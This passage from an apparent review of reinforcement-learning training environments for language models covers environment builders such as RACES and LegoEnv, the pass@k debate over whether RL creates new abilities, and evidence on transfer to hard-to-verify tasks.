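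CodeGym (2025) starts from programming problems, as SCALER does, but turns them into tasks with many steps. Suppose the original problem is to find a number in a sorted list. The environment can hide the list and give the policy one tool that reveals the number at a chosen position and another that submits an answer. The policy has to choose which position to reveal next, and the original solution still provides the correct answer. After training in CodeGym, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 8.7 points higher on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that has little in common with contest problems.

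EnvScaler (2026) builds simulated services, such as an online shop, without starting from an existing program. A language model chooses a topic, designs the database and writes the tools, and other programs check the final state of the database. The project produced 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios. In this kind of environment, the service's rules can easily contradict the verifier's checks.

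*LegoEnv* (2026) addresses that problem by writing both in the same form. A condition names a type of record, a filter, and how many records must pass it. For example, a service might allow payment of an invoice only if at least one approval record has that invoice's number and the status "approved". The verifier uses the same form to check the result, for instance to confirm that no overdue bill remains. The system combines small parts into an outline and drops the outline if the parts are incompatible. Otherwise, it builds the environment, revises it until the verifier passes a correctness test, and has a stronger model attempt the task. If every attempt fails, another agent looks for the cause and can either order a repair or keep the task as a hard one. The Tencent researchers faced the same difficult judgement when pass rates fell to zero.

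#### Joining existing environments

Xiang and colleagues' system, RACES, gets more variety from existing environments by joining two when the output of one has the same type as the input of the other. Both are deterministic programs, so running them in turn gives the right answer for the combination without a new solver. A pool of 300 environments has 89,700 ordered pairs and nearly 27 million ordered triples, although only those with matching types can be joined.

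Suppose one environment sorts a list, another replaces it with its running totals, and a third adds up its numbers. Starting from 3, 1, 2, the results are 1, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 6, then 10. RACES has four ways of turning environments into a problem:

| Operator | What the policy receives | What it must produce | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The list and the steps in order | Every intermediate result | Share of steps completed before the first error |
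| Sort | The list, the final answer 10 and the steps in random order | An order that leads to 10 | 1 or 0 |
| Select | The same, plus unneeded steps such as doubling every number | The right steps in a working order | 1 or 0 |
| Parallel | Several unrelated problems | An answer to each | Share of answers that are right |

The order matters in the example. Taking running totals before sorting gives 3, 4, 6, which add up to 13. But short chains are easy to guess. A chain of two steps has only two possible orders, so a random guess earns the full reward at least half the time, while a chain of six steps has 720 possible orders.

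RACES also discards chains that run for too long, repeat an earlier result or end in 0 or 1, since a policy could often guess such answers. The original 300 environments came from collections of algorithm problems, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from people. An environment stayed in the pool only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved its problems more than 95% of the time, which suggests that each environment is easy on its own and that most of the difficulty comes from combining them.

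The table shows average scores on benchmarks of programming, logic, mathematics, instruction following and long documents.

| Model and number of environments | Before training | Trained on separate environments | Trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 300 | 48.2% | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, 300 | 58.8% | 60.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 50 | 49.2% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
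| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 300 | 49.2% | 50.4% | 51.9% |

Training on combinations of 50 environments worked slightly better than training on 300 separate ones. It also improved skills that the environments do not obviously train. On the first model, the instruction-following score rose from 70.6% to 74.6% with combined environments and fell to 69.3% with separate ones.

The comparison does not hold computation constant. Each run had the same number of problems and training steps, but one combined problem could contain up to 12 tasks, and Xiang and colleagues note that combinations produce longer reasoning. A fairer baseline would train on more of the separate problems until both runs had generated the same amount of text. The smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

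Training reward can mislead when used to choose environments. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the reward rose faster and stayed higher with separate environments than with combinations, but the benchmark average for separate environments levelled off at around 50.5%, while the run on combinations kept improving until training ended. A quickly rising reward may just mean that the environments are easy to master.

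Longer chains did not clearly help. With the Sequential operator alone, averages ranged from 50.7% to 51.2% for chains of two to six steps. Xiang and colleagues see a peak at five steps, but the differences are too small to establish one. The mixture of three operators reached 51.9%, so varying the kind of question may matter more than lengthening the chain. Xiang and colleagues left Select out of the runs on this model because the model almost never received a reward on Select questions.

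### Collections and common interfaces

Published totals are hard to compare because builders count different things.

| Collection | Size | Starting material |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE | 400 environments | Hand-written |
| RACES | 300 environments before combination | Algorithm problems, a language model and people |
| SCALER | 2,739 environments | Programming contest problems |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 scenarios | Topics chosen by a language model |
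| SWE-smith | About 50,000 tasks in 128 projects | Working software |

Unlike a SWE-smith task, which is a single problem, an RLVE environment can generate any number of problems. The laboratories with the strongest models do not publish their training environments. DeepSeek was unusually open about its training data in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, which describes more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents. Public collections are large but uneven in quality, and the Tencent researchers rejected nearly all the environments they screened, some only because they were too easy.

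The number of environments is also a poor measure of variety, since a large collection can consist mostly of one subject, as EvoEnv's did with number theory. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have well-established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world. Without a measure of diversity, researchers can't tell whether a model would learn more from 10,000 environments than from 400.

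Common interfaces such as OpenEnv let a training program use environments from many builders without new code for each one. Prime Intellect's Verifiers library packages problems, interaction rules and scoring functions together, and the company runs a public hub for sharing these packages. Common interfaces could also improve experiments on transfer, because researchers could train on one group's environments and test on environments that another group built independently. This would remove the main weakness of RLVE's held-out test.

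### New abilities or more reliable ones

When a model improves on a task, it may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testing the starting model with a large k can reveal tasks that it already solves occasionally.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the policy solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

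| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Pass@256 before training | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Pass@256 after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A single attempt is now almost three times as likely to succeed, but with 256 attempts the policy can solve only half as many problems as before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in real models. RLVR often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it, according to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Zero-variance groups may partly explain this, since the policy learns nothing from problems it never solves.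 Training also makes the usual approach more probable, which leaves less probability for unusual ones, including those that a few hard problems need.

#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its responses varied. They report that it beat the starting model across a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Zeng and colleagues later trained a successor, ProRL-1.5B-v2, further with RLVE.

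Invented tasks provide further evidence, because researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model some made-up operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, in combinations it had not seen. The skill extended to longer chains than those in training, and to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Supervised training on the same data did not produce these results. Composing known operations is a limited kind of novelty, but much of mathematics and programming consists of it.

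A third study suggests why experiments disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. This supports adapting the difficulty of problems to the model's ability.

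#### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit. In each of three rounds, they gave a model up to 256 attempts at every training problem. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to ten problems it had barely solved and ten it had just failed to solve. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The table gives the change in pass@256, averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

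| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | With worked solutions and a curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Ordinary RLVR produced a large gain for one model and a large loss for another, so whether it extends what a model can do seems to depend heavily on the model. Averaging the results obscures this difference and makes them look like clear support for Yue and colleagues.

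Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the gain of 9.8 points, since the teacher's solutions added outside information. In Zhu and Han's experiment, the partial solutions may likewise explain some of the improvement. Of 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, the full method made 226 solvable. Total failures fell by only 188, to 350, so in 38 other cases a model could no longer solve a problem that it could solve before training. These counts are approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

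The models' low scores before training are a more serious concern. In this setup, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts, whereas DeepSeek reports 86% for a single attempt. The test probably cut off the model's long responses before it reached an answer. If so, some of the gains may come from learning to answer before the cutoff, and the measured limit on what the model can solve is partly a result of the test setup.

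#### What pass@k can miss

Pass@k can make a starting model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Cai and colleagues note that studies using such measures tend to report results more favourable to RLVR.

The measure can also make an old ability look new. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it does fail them all, training that raises its success rate to 5% will appear to have created the ability.

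For long tasks, the distinction between new and more reliable abilities becomes less clear. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but a user would reasonably say that it can now do something it couldn't do before.

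### Tasks that no program can check

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks with checkable answers. Practice at puzzles might not help a model with other things a user may want, such as choosing a promising experiment or judging an argument.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

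METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that models currently do worse on tasks that need judgement than on checkable ones, but not that they have stopped improving on them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

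Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues against expecting AI to stay narrow. On a set of more than a thousand conceptual arguments from the nonprofit Redwood Research, models' scores have steadily approached experts' scores and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, and attributes part of the progress to skills carrying over from easier-to-verify ones.

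The trends support the claim that models are improving at such work, but they don't show that the improvement carried over from other tasks. It could also come from training directly on legal work and conceptual arguments, with rubrics or expert graders, or from better pretraining, which would probably help with everything. Another of Todd's examples is closer to verifiable than it looks, because it measures research taste by how little computation a model's experiments need to reach a given result, which a program can record.

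Epoch AI's data weakly suggest that progress may not carry over fully even between checkable tasks. Progress accelerated on three of its measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models must solve these problems without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also warns that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change in pace reliably.

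#### What frontier results can show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers both public and unreleased models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

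The assessment was not designed to measure transfer, and outsiders could not use it to do so. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders also cannot tell from a frontier model's high score on a judged task whether the skill came from checkable environments, because they do not know what else was in the training. Failures are a little more informative. If models trained extensively on mathematics and code still design tests that METR's staff find useless, that training has not yet been enough to teach them to design useful ones, whatever else the laboratories added.

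Controlled experiments can separate the causes, but they have mostly used tests with checkable answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate solutions often lost general abilities. The tests included science questions, coding and instruction following, so the study is good evidence that learning transfers between subjects, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to judgement.

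A direct test would compare three copies of one model. One would train only on checkable environments, another would train only on judged tasks with the same amount of computation, and the third would get no further training. Experts would then rate research plans or legal advice from all three without knowing which copy produced which. How much better the first copy scored than the third would measure how much carries over from checkable environments, and the gap between the first and second would show how much training directly on judged tasks adds.
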